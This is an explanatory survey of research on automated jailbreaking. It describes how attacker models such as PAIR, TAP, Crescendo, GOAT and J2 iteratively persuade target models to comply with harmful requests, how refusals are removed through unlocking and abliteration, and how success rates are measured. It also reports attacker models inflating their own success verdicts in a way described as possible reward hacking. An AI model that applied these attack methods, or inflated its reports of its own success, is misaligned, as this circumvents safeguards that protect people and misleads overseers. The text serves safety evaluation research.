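# Frontier and reasoning models as automated jailbreak attackers

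## How one language model attacks another

Companies train the large language models they release to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which takes skill and time. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a second language model writes a prompt, receives the first model's reply and writes another prompt. Developers can use these systems to find weaknesses before release, a practice called automated red teaming, but other people can use them maliciously.

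Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, some of it harmful. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next steps as supervised fine-tuning on curated examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards answers that people prefer. After this training, a model will usually recognise a harmful request and decline it, but it keeps much of the underlying knowledge. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) therefore describes a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. Many companies also place filters around the model to screen prompts and replies.

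Some attacks require access to the target model's internals. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to compute a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply when the attacker appends it to a request. A typical run takes about 256,000 queries per request. Black-box attacks require only the ability to send text and get text back, which any customer has, and they often succeed within a few dozen queries.

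### The basic loop

Three models take part. The attacker model writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and the judge model decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set the pattern with a method they named PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It begins with a standing instruction that tells the attacker which harmful request to pursue and what general style of argument to try. Then it runs in four steps:

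1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply together.
4. If the score indicates failure, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a revised prompt.

The loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. The attacker keeps the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each new prompt with no record of what it has already refused. Before each new attempt, the attacker must also write a short assessment of how to improve on the previous one.

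Chao and colleagues found that many short searches worked better than a few long ones, so by default PAIR runs 30 streams of at most three rounds each, or up to 90 queries per request. Their main attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model. Such choices were typical because models with thorough safety training usually refuse to take part, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025).

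The attacker runs inside a fixed program, called its scaffold, which sets its steps, its memory and the feedback it gets. Early attack methods differ mainly in their scaffolds.

### Branching, persuasion and escalation

PAIR refines one prompt at a time within each stream. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which searches a tree of prompts instead. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt, and an evaluator model deletes those that have drifted from the original request. The rest go to the target, and the ten highest-scoring prompts survive into the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per step and no deletions.

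Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP without each addition. Branching accounted for most of the gain in success rate, while pruning mainly saved queries. Full TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of 50 requests, with 22.5 queries on average. Without pruning, which deletes off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers ran that version 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked.

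Another approach uses no feedback from the target. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew up a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, ranging from logical appeal to false promises. Their attacker takes a harmful request and the name of one technique and, in a single pass, rewrites the request as a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) that uses the technique. Any search consists of trying another technique. Capable models often refused to do even this paraphrasing, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to do it reliably.

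Crescendo, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with a harmless question on a related subject, and each later question builds on what the target has just written. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the target's conversation history but keeps the refusal in the attacker's, and the attacker tries another wording, up to ten times. A small test on Llama 2 70B, using a mild request for profanity, suggests that much of the attack's success comes from the target's own earlier answers. After two preparatory questions, the final question had a 99.9% chance of getting a reply that began by complying. Without the first question, the chance fell to 17.3%. It fell below 1% when the final question named the forbidden word instead of referring to the model's own text.

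In all four methods, a researcher has decided in advance how the attack should proceed. A reasoning model, which has learned to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering, could take over some of that planning. Before each message, it can diagnose the last refusal, compare several approaches and decide what the next reply has to establish for a later question to work. PAIR's written assessment is a limited form of this planning, but the scaffold requires it and the target never sees more than one prompt. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gave reasoning models one system prompt and let them conduct ten-turn conversations on their own. The models planned in a scratchpad hidden from the target, which would have had good grounds to refuse if it had seen the plan.

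### Requests and judges

Three collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench, a list of 520 requests written by a language model, was the most reused dataset in the 76 red-teaming papers that *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for testing attacks on them. StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), combines 313 forbidden prompts with a scorer that gives refusals zero and grades other replies on how specific and convincing they are.

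The scorer was a response to inflated claims. Many earlier studies treated a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so nonsense and evasive replies counted as jailbreaks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when measured by phrase matching, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a judge model following StrongREJECT's criteria. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

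Better judges still give different success rates. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 520 replies from Llama 3 and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. Reply length also affects the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens (word fragments) the target may generate can shift a success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

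### What a success rate counts

Papers report the attack success rate (ASR) either as the share of attempts that the judge marked as successful or, more often, as the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the usual figure is a fraction of requests. ASR@N is explicitly the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeded.

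PAIR's reported success rate against models called GPT-4 ranges from 40% to 76%. Chao and colleagues report 48%, and Mehrotra and colleagues report 60%. Russinovich and colleagues report both 40% and 76% from one experiment with a fixed setup, in which PAIR succeeded in 40% of its runs and, over ten runs, broke 76% of the requests at least once. The three teams used different attackers and judging procedures, and at least two of them used different versions of GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues used the same 50 AdvBench requests, while Chao and colleagues used a separate list of 100.

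The arithmetic behind such jumps is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails 25 times in a row with probability 0.95^25, or about 28%. Its ASR@25 is therefore about 72%, and the increase from 5% comes entirely from making more attempts. Over 90 attempts, PAIR's maximum, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

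Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate success over repeated attempts. It overestimates when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equal groups of requests, one where attempts succeed 10% of the time and one where they never do. ASR@25 is then about 46%, because more attempts don't help with the second group. PAIR's results show the same pattern. At a 40% success rate per run, ten independent runs would break more than 99% of requests, but Russinovich and colleagues observed 76%. The formula can also underestimate success, because an attacker that learns from each refusal may do better on its tenth attempt than on its first.

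Counting success per request instead of per run can change which attack ranks higher, so the better attack can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In the same experiment, Russinovich and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with about a hundred examples of harmful exchanges. It succeeded in 37% of runs, slightly less often than PAIR. Over ten runs, however, it broke 86% of requests, well ahead of PAIR, because PAIR's successes were more concentrated on the same requests.

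Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge partly for its low false-alarm rate, which was 7% in a test on 100 prompts and replies. If those errors were independent, 25 failed attempts would still produce at least one false success on about 84% of requests. Real errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of reply, so the success rate is probably inflated by less than this, but measuring it over many attempts still requires a much more accurate judge than measuring it over one.

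A jailbreak's success rate should be compared with the rate from simply repeating the same request without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of 160 requests from an earlier benchmark to Llama 2 7B 50 times, unaltered, with the randomness of the model's output increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, also over roughly 50 attempts. The two teams' judges were not identical, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, but the jailbreak's contribution is still much smaller than its 88% success rate suggests.

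Pooling results across models raises the figure again. Panfilov and colleagues do this in a limited way. They run four attack methods with up to 25 attempts per request and, for each pairing of attacker and target, keep the rate of the most successful method, which is a reasonable measure of worst-case risk for one target. Hagendorff and colleagues pool much more broadly to get their headline figure of 97.14%. They set four attackers on nine targets, for 36 pairings, and counted a request as broken if any attacker got the highest harm score from any target. All but two of their 70 requests met that standard. If each pairing had only a 10% chance of breaking a given request, independently of the others, the pooled rate would be about 98%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave a maximally harmful answer to two of the 70 requests (2.86%) with all four attackers' results combined.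 The pooled figure means that almost every request got a maximally harmful answer from at least one of the nine models, not that any one of them fails 97% of the time.

Two questions remain. The first is whether anyone can get strong models to attack at all, given that their makers train them to refuse. The second is whether attackers are improving faster than targets' defenses. Answering the second requires comparing different models on the same requests, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

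## Attacker refusals and the use of uncensored models

Models with thorough safety training usually refuse to write attacks, so researchers in 2023 and 2024 chose attackers that were both capable and unlikely to refuse. PAIR's main attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, and Panfilov and colleagues give Vicuna-13B as another typical choice. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had little safety training.

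### Attackers in the early experiments

Chao and colleagues tested how much the choice of attacker mattered for PAIR. They ran three attackers against the same target, Vicuna-13B, using the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark.

| Attacker | Parameters | Requests broken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
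| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three models and did worst, which surprised Chao and colleagues. They suggested that it had more safety training than the other two and was harder to keep to the fixed layout that PAIR's program can read. With an open-weight model, they could write the first few characters of each reply themselves, and the model would continue in the right layout. They could not do this with GPT-3.5, which also tended to invent an assessment of its progress before it had made any attempt. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed. Chance also plays some part, since Mixtral scored 93% against the same target in another of the paper's tests, so its 10-point lead over Vicuna is less secure than its 19-point lead over GPT-3.5.

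Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker for Crescendo, but they warned that an attacker's safety training can make it resist writing the prompts. This is probably less of a problem for Crescendo than for PAIR, because Crescendo's questions look harmless individually, whereas PAIR's instructions explicitly call for a jailbreak. Safety training also interfered with GPT-4's work as the judge. It sometimes recognised that a reply had fulfilled the harmful request but refused to mark it as a success, citing its safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 check to reverse such verdicts.

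A company that trains its own models can avoid attacker refusals by keeping a model without safety training. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, describe a system built at Meta in which the attacker chooses among seven known jailbreak techniques during a conversation of up to five turns. They identify the attacker only as a generic "helpful-only" model. Its training included many requests on the border between harmless and harmful, for which the desired response was always the helpful one. It was not specifically trained to attack and learned the techniques from its instructions. GOAT succeeded on 97% of the JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, counting a request as a success if any of ten conversations worked. Outside researchers can copy the method but cannot rerun the experiment with the same attacker.

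### How often attackers refuse

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, measured attacker refusal directly while looking for a model to run their attack method. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to pursue 100 harmful requests against each of three targets, and it produced usable attacks for only 16%, 17% and 21% of the requests. The rates varied little between targets, which suggests that the attacker was limited by its own training. The attacks it completed were mostly weak, because it tended to refuse when a stronger prompt was needed. Although the instructions presented the work as red teaming, only the Qwen 3 family, of all the models tried, cooperated consistently across all the requests.

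*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a training method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Qwen models refused the attacker's role less than 0.11% of the time, but some versions of Llama 3.1 8B began refusing it after about 200 training steps. The paper attributes the Llama refusals to that model's known tendency to refuse too much.

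Panfilov and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red teaming, but one of the papers contains no evidence of this. Kritz and colleagues, in the first paper, did work on persuading such models to attack. The second, *Improving LLM Outputs Against Jailbreak Attacks with Expert Model Integration* (Tsmindashvili, Kolkhidashvili and colleagues, 2025), presents a defense, a small classifier that helps car-dealership chatbots recognise malicious or off-topic messages. Tsmindashvili and colleagues used open-source language models to generate malicious questions for the classifier's training data, but they did not test whether safety-trained models would refuse to write such questions or to attack another model. The claim is still well founded, because Rahman and colleagues measured these refusals and Zeng and colleagues also encountered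 them.

### How refusals distort a success rate

For a single attempt, the measured success rate is a product of two probabilities:

measured success = P(attacker cooperates) × P(attack succeeds, given that the attacker cooperates).

This holds as long as an attempt that the attacker refuses never counts as a success. Here, an attacker cooperates only if it writes a prompt the scaffold can use. Panfilov and colleagues, for instance, count an attempt as a failure if the attacker's output does not fit the required template.

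Refusals can cause a strong attacker to rank below a weaker one. Suppose a strong attacker cooperates on 40% of attempts and succeeds on 50% of those, for a measured success rate of 20%. A weaker, uncensored attacker that always cooperates and succeeds 30% of the time would rank higher, even though the strong attacker succeeds more often when it cooperates.

Repeated attempts can hide the effect of refusals or make it larger. If the strong attacker refuses at random, it will cooperate on some of its 25 attempts at almost every request, and both attackers' ASR@25 will be above 99%. If it instead always cooperates on 40% of the requests and never on the others, its ASR@25 cannot exceed 40%, while the weaker attacker's is still above 99%. Real attackers probably fall between these cases, since they refuse some kinds of request more readily than others. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.3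 70B completed attacks for at most 21% of the requests, so its success rate could not have exceeded 21%, however vulnerable the targets were.

PAIR's comparison of attackers has the same weakness. Mixtral scored 88% overall and GPT-3.5 scored 69%, but GPT-3.5 may have been just as good an attacker when it cooperated. If it wrote usable prompts for 78% of the requests and broke 88% of those, its overall score would be 69%. Chao and colleagues measured only the overall success rate, so their result does not show that GPT-3.5 was worse at persuading the target.

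### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest way to avoid attacker refusals is to choose a model with little safety training, as the early studies did, but such a model may also be weak. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Panfilov and colleagues measured 25% for Vicuna-13B, 40% for Mixtral and 62% for Qwen 2.5 72B, all after removing the models' refusals. An experiment with Vicuna is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable attacker could do. Rahman and colleagues similarly warn that their own results may not carry over to attackers that are more capable than Qwen 3 or have different safety training.

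Researchers can make more open-weight models available as attackers by unlocking them, which means fine-tuning them on harmful examples until they stop refusing. Panfilov and colleagues used about 1,500 examples and unlocked 22 models. This works because a small amount of further training can undo safety training. At first, some of the unlocked models answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target. The researchers countered this by training the models further on about 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The smallest models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, were the hardest to unlock and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards.

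Panfilov and colleagues tested each model before and after unlocking. Scores on MMLU-Pro moved by at most 4 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only three models lost more than 5 points, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The larger drop was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about content and layout. Scores fell for 20 of the 22 models, by up to 18 points. Four of the Qwen 2.5 models and Mistral Small 24B lost between 14 and 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, which refused most of the requests from Rahman and colleagues, lost none.

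The drop on IFEval matters because an attacker has to follow long instructions and put its prompts into an exact template. Unlocking can therefore reduce refusals but cause more errors in following the instructions or template, and it does so more for some models than for others. To check whether unlocking worked, Panfilov and colleagues put harmful requests directly to the unlocked models and counted how often they complied. This test doesn't directly measure compliance with instructions to attack another model, which is similar but not the same.

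Abliteration removes refusals by editing a model's weights. It builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reports that one "direction" largely controls whether a model refuses. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern in those numbers. Deleting the refusal pattern from the weights should stop the refusals and leave most other abilities intact.

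Researchers usually use general benchmarks to check whether abliteration reduces a model's capability. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) uses tests of factual knowledge, everyday common sense, and mathematics (GSM8K). It describes mathematics as especially sensitive, because a small disturbance early in a calculation can make the final answer wrong. The measured losses are modest. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), the average change in capability across 42 edited models ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

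The effect of abliteration can also vary with the random seed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* repeated the procedure on two small models with a different seed, and the share of requests that the edited models refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often an abliterated model cooperates, because the edit alone does not determine it.

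*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports changes that ordinary benchmarks could miss. It compares original and abliterated versions of two models on a decision task that gave them no reason to refuse. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, but the abliterated versions still behaved differently. The abliterated Gemma model expressed less confidence than the original, while the abliterated Qwen model expressed more. An attacker must repeatedly decide whether to persist or change course, so such shifts might affect its success, though the experiment did not test attacks.

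All this evidence on whether unlocking or abliteration makes a model less capable is indirect, because none of these tests measures skill at attacking. A more direct test would take a model that already cooperates, such as Qwen 3, and compare its attack success rate before and after either procedure. Since the model would rarely refuse, any change would come from the procedure itself. Rahman and colleagues suggest a related experiment that varies the attacker and records both how often it cooperates and how often it succeeds.

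### Which early conclusions hold up

Low success rates are the least reliable of the early results. With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Llama 2 on 4% of requests, Claude 1 on 3% and Claude 2 on none. Chao and colleagues credited the targets' safety training, but a weak attacker would also have produced low rates. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo by hand, without an attacker model, and got both Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B to comply on all ten tasks they tried, with at most four attempts per task. Their tasks were different from PAIR's, so this comparison is rough.

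In the Crescendo experiments, GPT-4 as the automated attacker never succeeded on two of the tasks against Llama 2 70B, but the researchers succeeded on both by hand. It also failed on 9 of 100 HarmBench requests, and the researchers then succeeded on all nine manually. These failures came from the automated attacker, whether it refused or lacked the skill. The targets' safety training also mattered. Panfilov and colleagues later found the Llama 2 models unusually hard to break even with unlocked attackers, so Llama 2 was probably tougher than most models of its time, though not as tough as PAIR's 4% success rate suggests.

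Attacker refusals cast much less doubt on high success rates than on low ones, because refusals can only lower a measured rate. A high rate is therefore a minimum for what the same attacker could achieve if it never refused. GOAT's 88% against GPT-4 Turbo is strong evidence that the target was vulnerable, even though no one outside Meta can examine the attacker. The judge's errors and the number of attempts are still reasons for caution.

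Comparisons between targets also hold up fairly well if the attacker stays the same. For example, an attacker that always cooperated might break one target 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. If it cooperates only 40% of the time, it will score 20% and 10%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. This assumes that the attacker refuses about equally often against each target, which is roughly consistent with the 16% to 21% that Rahman and colleagues found. The comparison stops being useful when every score is close to zero. PAIR's results of 4%, 3% and 0% do not show which of Llama 2, Claude 1 and Claude 2 was the most robust.

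Using the same attacker throughout is less of a safeguard when comparing attack methods, because a model may accept one method's instructions and refuse another's. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 for every method that needed an attacker. Against GPT-4 as the target, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and PAIR in 40.0%. Some of that gap could come from GPT-4 refusing PAIR's more explicit instructions. Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite order overall when they ran both methods with unlocked attackers and similar numbers of queries. They attribute Crescendo's original success to GPT-4's ability. Under either explanation, the original ranking may apply only when GPT-4 is the attacker. Pavlova and colleagues used a cleaner design, rerunning Crescendo with their own helpful-only model in place of GPT-4. They still found GOAT more successful.

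The early experiments are weakest as evidence about change over time. Success rates can fall because a newer attacker has more safety training and refuses more often, or because an older attacker is too weak for newer targets, and either decline could look like better defenses. Unlocking and abliteration can reduce refusals, and a 2026 audit of successive model releases used abliterated attackers. But both procedures require access to a model's weights, which the developers of the strongest closed models do not release. Panfilov and colleagues could therefore use closed models only as targets, and anyone outside those companies who wanted to test such models as attackers had to get them to cooperate despite their safety training.

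## Experiments that persuade frontier models to attack

Unlike unlocking and abliteration, persuasion works through conversation alone and doesn't require a model's weights. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used it to turn some of the strongest closed models of the time into attackers. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies training data and safety testing to AI developers. A person first persuades a refusal-trained model to help jailbreak other models, and the model then carries out attacks without further human help. The researchers call the persuaded model a J2 ("jailbreaking to jailbreak") attacker.

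The team published the paper in February 2025 and revised it in May. The revision added newer attackers, several of them reasoning models, so the two versions have different headline results.

### One conversation for many models

An experienced red-teamer on the team talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it replied like an assistant that had knowingly agreed to help with jailbreaking. The team sought knowing agreement so that the model could then follow plain instructions. If they had tricked it into thinking the work was harmless, or presented the work as fiction, every later instruction would have had to keep up the pretence. The red-teamer then spent several more turns giving the model general guidance on how jailbreaks work.

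The researchers saved this exchange and placed it, unedited, at the start of their conversations with other models. A language model continues the conversation history it receives, so another model receives Claude's replies as if they were its own and continues from a point where it appears to have already agreed. This may partly explain why one conversation persuaded most of the models, though the experiments did not isolate this effect.

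The shortcut depends on access through an API, the programming interface that companies sell to developers. Li, Han and colleagues point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that API customers can edit a model's earlier replies. People using an ordinary chat window cannot, so they would have to persuade each model from the beginning.

If F is the original model and X is whatever instructions come next, the J2 attacker is

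J2(X) = F(persuasion + guidance + X).

Persuading a model to attack does not change its weights, so it avoids the loss of instruction-following that Panfilov and colleagues measured after unlocking. However, the model also keeps its refusal training and can start refusing at any point in the attack.

Scale AI has kept the persuasion conversation private. On the paper's web page, it argues that publishing the method was justified because any determined team could discover the techniques, but that withholding the prompts would help prevent misuse. As with Meta's GOAT, outside researchers therefore cannot rerun the experiment with the same attacker.

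### Which models agreed

Kritz and colleagues tried several versions of the persuasive conversation, using 40 HarmBench requests, and counted how often each model's next reply contained a stock refusal phrase. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed after fairly short conversations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku needed much more persuasion. The total length of the human's messages best predicted agreement, probably because longer conversations contained more arguments. The team used the longest version for its attacks.

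That version turned nearly every model in the revised paper's feasibility test into a working attacker. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini, o4-mini and o3.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of two exceptions. It often agreed at first but went back to refusing in later turns, even after the program had persuaded it again. Counting refusal phrases in a single reply therefore overstated how well the persuasion worked. Anthropic released the more cooperative version four months later under the same name, so a newer version of a model is not necessarily more likely to refuse to attack.

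The other exception was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Hagendorff and colleagues later used it successfully as an attacker with only a system prompt, so its failure here does not mean it lacked the ability to attack.

Some of the converted models agreed to help but later refused to continue, which Kritz and colleagues call "regret". This happened most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usually in the first planning stage, when the model learned which harmful request to pursue. The program searches the planning replies for typical refusal phrases. When it finds one, it sends a fixed message that refers back to the earlier agreement. The researchers rewrote this message several times until it restarted the attack in most cases. The refusal and the message stay in the attacker's history until the program moves to another strategy.

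In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o agreed to attack but wrote poor attack prompts, and the researchers said they might not have found the best way to instruct it. This largely resolves an apparent disagreement about the model. Scale AI's blog post on the first version, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, says GPT-4o was "not able to red-team" with similar prompting, whereas the revised paper counts it among the models that can be converted.

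GPT-4o and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did badly as attackers, but for different reasons. GPT-4o cooperated but lacked skill, at least with these instructions, while Claude rarely cooperated for long enough to show how skilled it was. The researchers could distinguish these two problems only by reading the logs, because the success rates alone would look similar.

### Planning, attack and debrief

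A J2 attacker works in three-stage cycles. In the planning stage, the program gives the attacker a harmful request and a strategy, and the attacker works out an approach in text that the target never sees. In the attack stage, it holds a conversation of fixed length with the target, which receives the attacker's messages as ordinary user messages. In the debrief, a judge model writes a report on the conversation. The attacker reads the report, scores its own attempt out of five and states whether another try could do better.

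If the attempt fails, the attacker keeps the whole record. Before cycle i + 1, its history is

persuasion + guidance + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cᵢ,

where each C contains the plan, conversation and debrief from one cycle. By its tenth cycle, the attacker can therefore compare nine complete failures. PAIR's attacker also sees its past attempts, but each of its streams lasts at most three rounds. GOAT's attacker starts every conversation without any record of the earlier ones.

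After ten failed cycles, the program deletes them from the history, keeps the persuasion and guidance, and moves on to the next strategy. The team wrote nine strategies from its own experience jailbreaking models by hand. Some describe a technique in detail, such as presenting a request as fiction or as technical documentation, while one lets the attacker choose its own approach. Letting the attacker choose from all nine strategies at once produced worse results than going through them in order. A J2 attacker, used as a chatbot, helped write several of the strategies and some of the program's code.

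With nine strategies and ten cycles each, an attacker can hold up to 90 conversations about a single request. At six turns per conversation, that is up to 540 messages to the target. In the study, a request counts as broken if any of these conversations succeeds.

In tests against GPT-4o with conversations of one, three, six and ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with three and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with six. Gemini did better when it asked fairly directly, and Claude when it spread the attack over more messages. In longer conversations, both tended to drift from the harmful request into unrelated discussion. The researchers chose these settings using 50 of the 200 HarmBench requests on which they later reported results, so the final success rates may be slightly inflated.

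### Why the attacker could not judge itself

At first, the attacker judged its own success. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand and found many false successes. Some replies it had counted, such as instructions that only made sense within a fictional world, looked alarming but contained nothing harmful. Some of these verdicts may have been mistakes, and others may have been reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Lenient judging lets an attacker finish sooner if its work ends when it reports success.

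The team therefore used a separate copy of GPT-4o as the judge. It lists what a reply must contain to fulfil the request and checks the conversation against that list. It ignores harmful content that the target only repeated from the attacker. But the attacker receives the judge's report, so over several cycles it could learn to satisfy this particular judge.

A second judge guards against that. The attacker never sees this judge's instructions or verdicts, and a conversation counts as a success only if the first judge accepts it and the second scores it five out of five. The second judge's instructions exclude harms that depend on things that do not exist in real life, and they assign the lowest score to any attacker that inserts fake judge comments into the conversation.

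The researchers took the second judge from ActorAttack, an earlier method in which language models conduct attacks over several turns. ActorAttack used GPT-4o as the judge, but in the revision Kritz and colleagues used o3 because they found that GPT-4o agreed less well with people. One weakness is that o3 was also an attacker, so it rechecked successes that another copy of itself had produced. The judge scores only the target's reply, which limits the problem, but a human check of o3's successes would be more convincing.

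Requiring two judges to agree reduces false successes, which matters when an attacker has up to 90 chances to produce one. It can also cause the study to miss real successes. If the first judge wrongly ends a search and the second rejects the result, the request counts as a failure, even though the attack might have succeeded with more cycles.

### Results on HarmBench

The main experiments used HarmBench's 200 standard text requests. The first version of the paper compared two J2 attackers with several earlier methods. In the table, each figure is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

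| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 24.0% |
| J2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 14.5% |
| Either J2 attacker | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 29.5% |
| PAIR | 39.0% | – | – | 3.0% |
| ActorAttack | 84.5% | – | – | 66.5% |
| Best-of-N | 88.7% | 49.7% | – | 78.0% |
| Bijection | 72.3% | – | – | 91.2% |

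The paper's abstract and Scale AI's blog post give the two main results against GPT-4o as 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the paper's introduction and detailed results reverse these figures. The difference is only four requests out of 200, which is weak evidence that either model was the better attacker.

Both J2 attackers did very well against three of the targets and badly against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kritz and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training, which uses a written set of principles, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The two attackers also succeeded on partly different requests. Gemini succeeded on 48 of the 200 requests against Claude, and Claude succeeded on 29 against a copy of itself. Together they succeeded on 59, so 11 of Claude's successes were on requests where Gemini had failed.

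Three of the earlier methods in the table did much better against Claude. ActorAttack succeeded on 66.5% of the requests. Best-of-N, which tries a very large number of randomly altered versions of a request, reached 78.0%, and Bijection, which puts the request into an invented code, reached 91.2%. The figures for Best-of-N and Bijection come from their creators' tests on 159 of the requests, so small differences mean little, but both are far above 24.0%. Scale AI's blog post acknowledges that algorithmic attacks did better against strongly defended models but says they need access to a model's internals. These attacks on Claude cannot have needed that access, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights.

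The revised paper reports higher success rates with newer attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of the requests, and o3 jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 60.5%, the highest rate of any J2 attacker on that target. The o3 result is the larger improvement, since the best single J2 attacker in the first version reached only 24.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o3 rate is still lower than those for ActorAttack, Best-of-N and Bijection in the table, though differences in judging make the comparison rough. Against o4-mini, a newer target, o3 was again the best attacker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as successful.

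### Comparison with human red-teamers

Human red-teamers jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% of the same 200 requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best J2 attacker, succeeded on 97.5%, one request fewer, so it did about as well as the humans against this target.

The human figure comes from a procedure that Li and colleagues had developed at Scale AI. Up to three people work on each request, one after another, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing the earlier attempts. Other people review the apparent successes, and in the original procedure GPT-4o made a final check. For the J2 study, six red-teamers employed by Scale AI attacked GPT-4o in this way, but people did all the checking because the researchers considered them more reliable than GPT-4o.

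People could spend up to 90 minutes on a request, while a J2 attacker could hold up to 90 conversations and remember its failures within each strategy. Because the conditions differ, Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between human and automated success rates. The results show that J2 attackers can find about as many weaknesses in GPT-4o as skilled people can under a time limit, but not that a J2 attacker is as good as a person in any single conversation.

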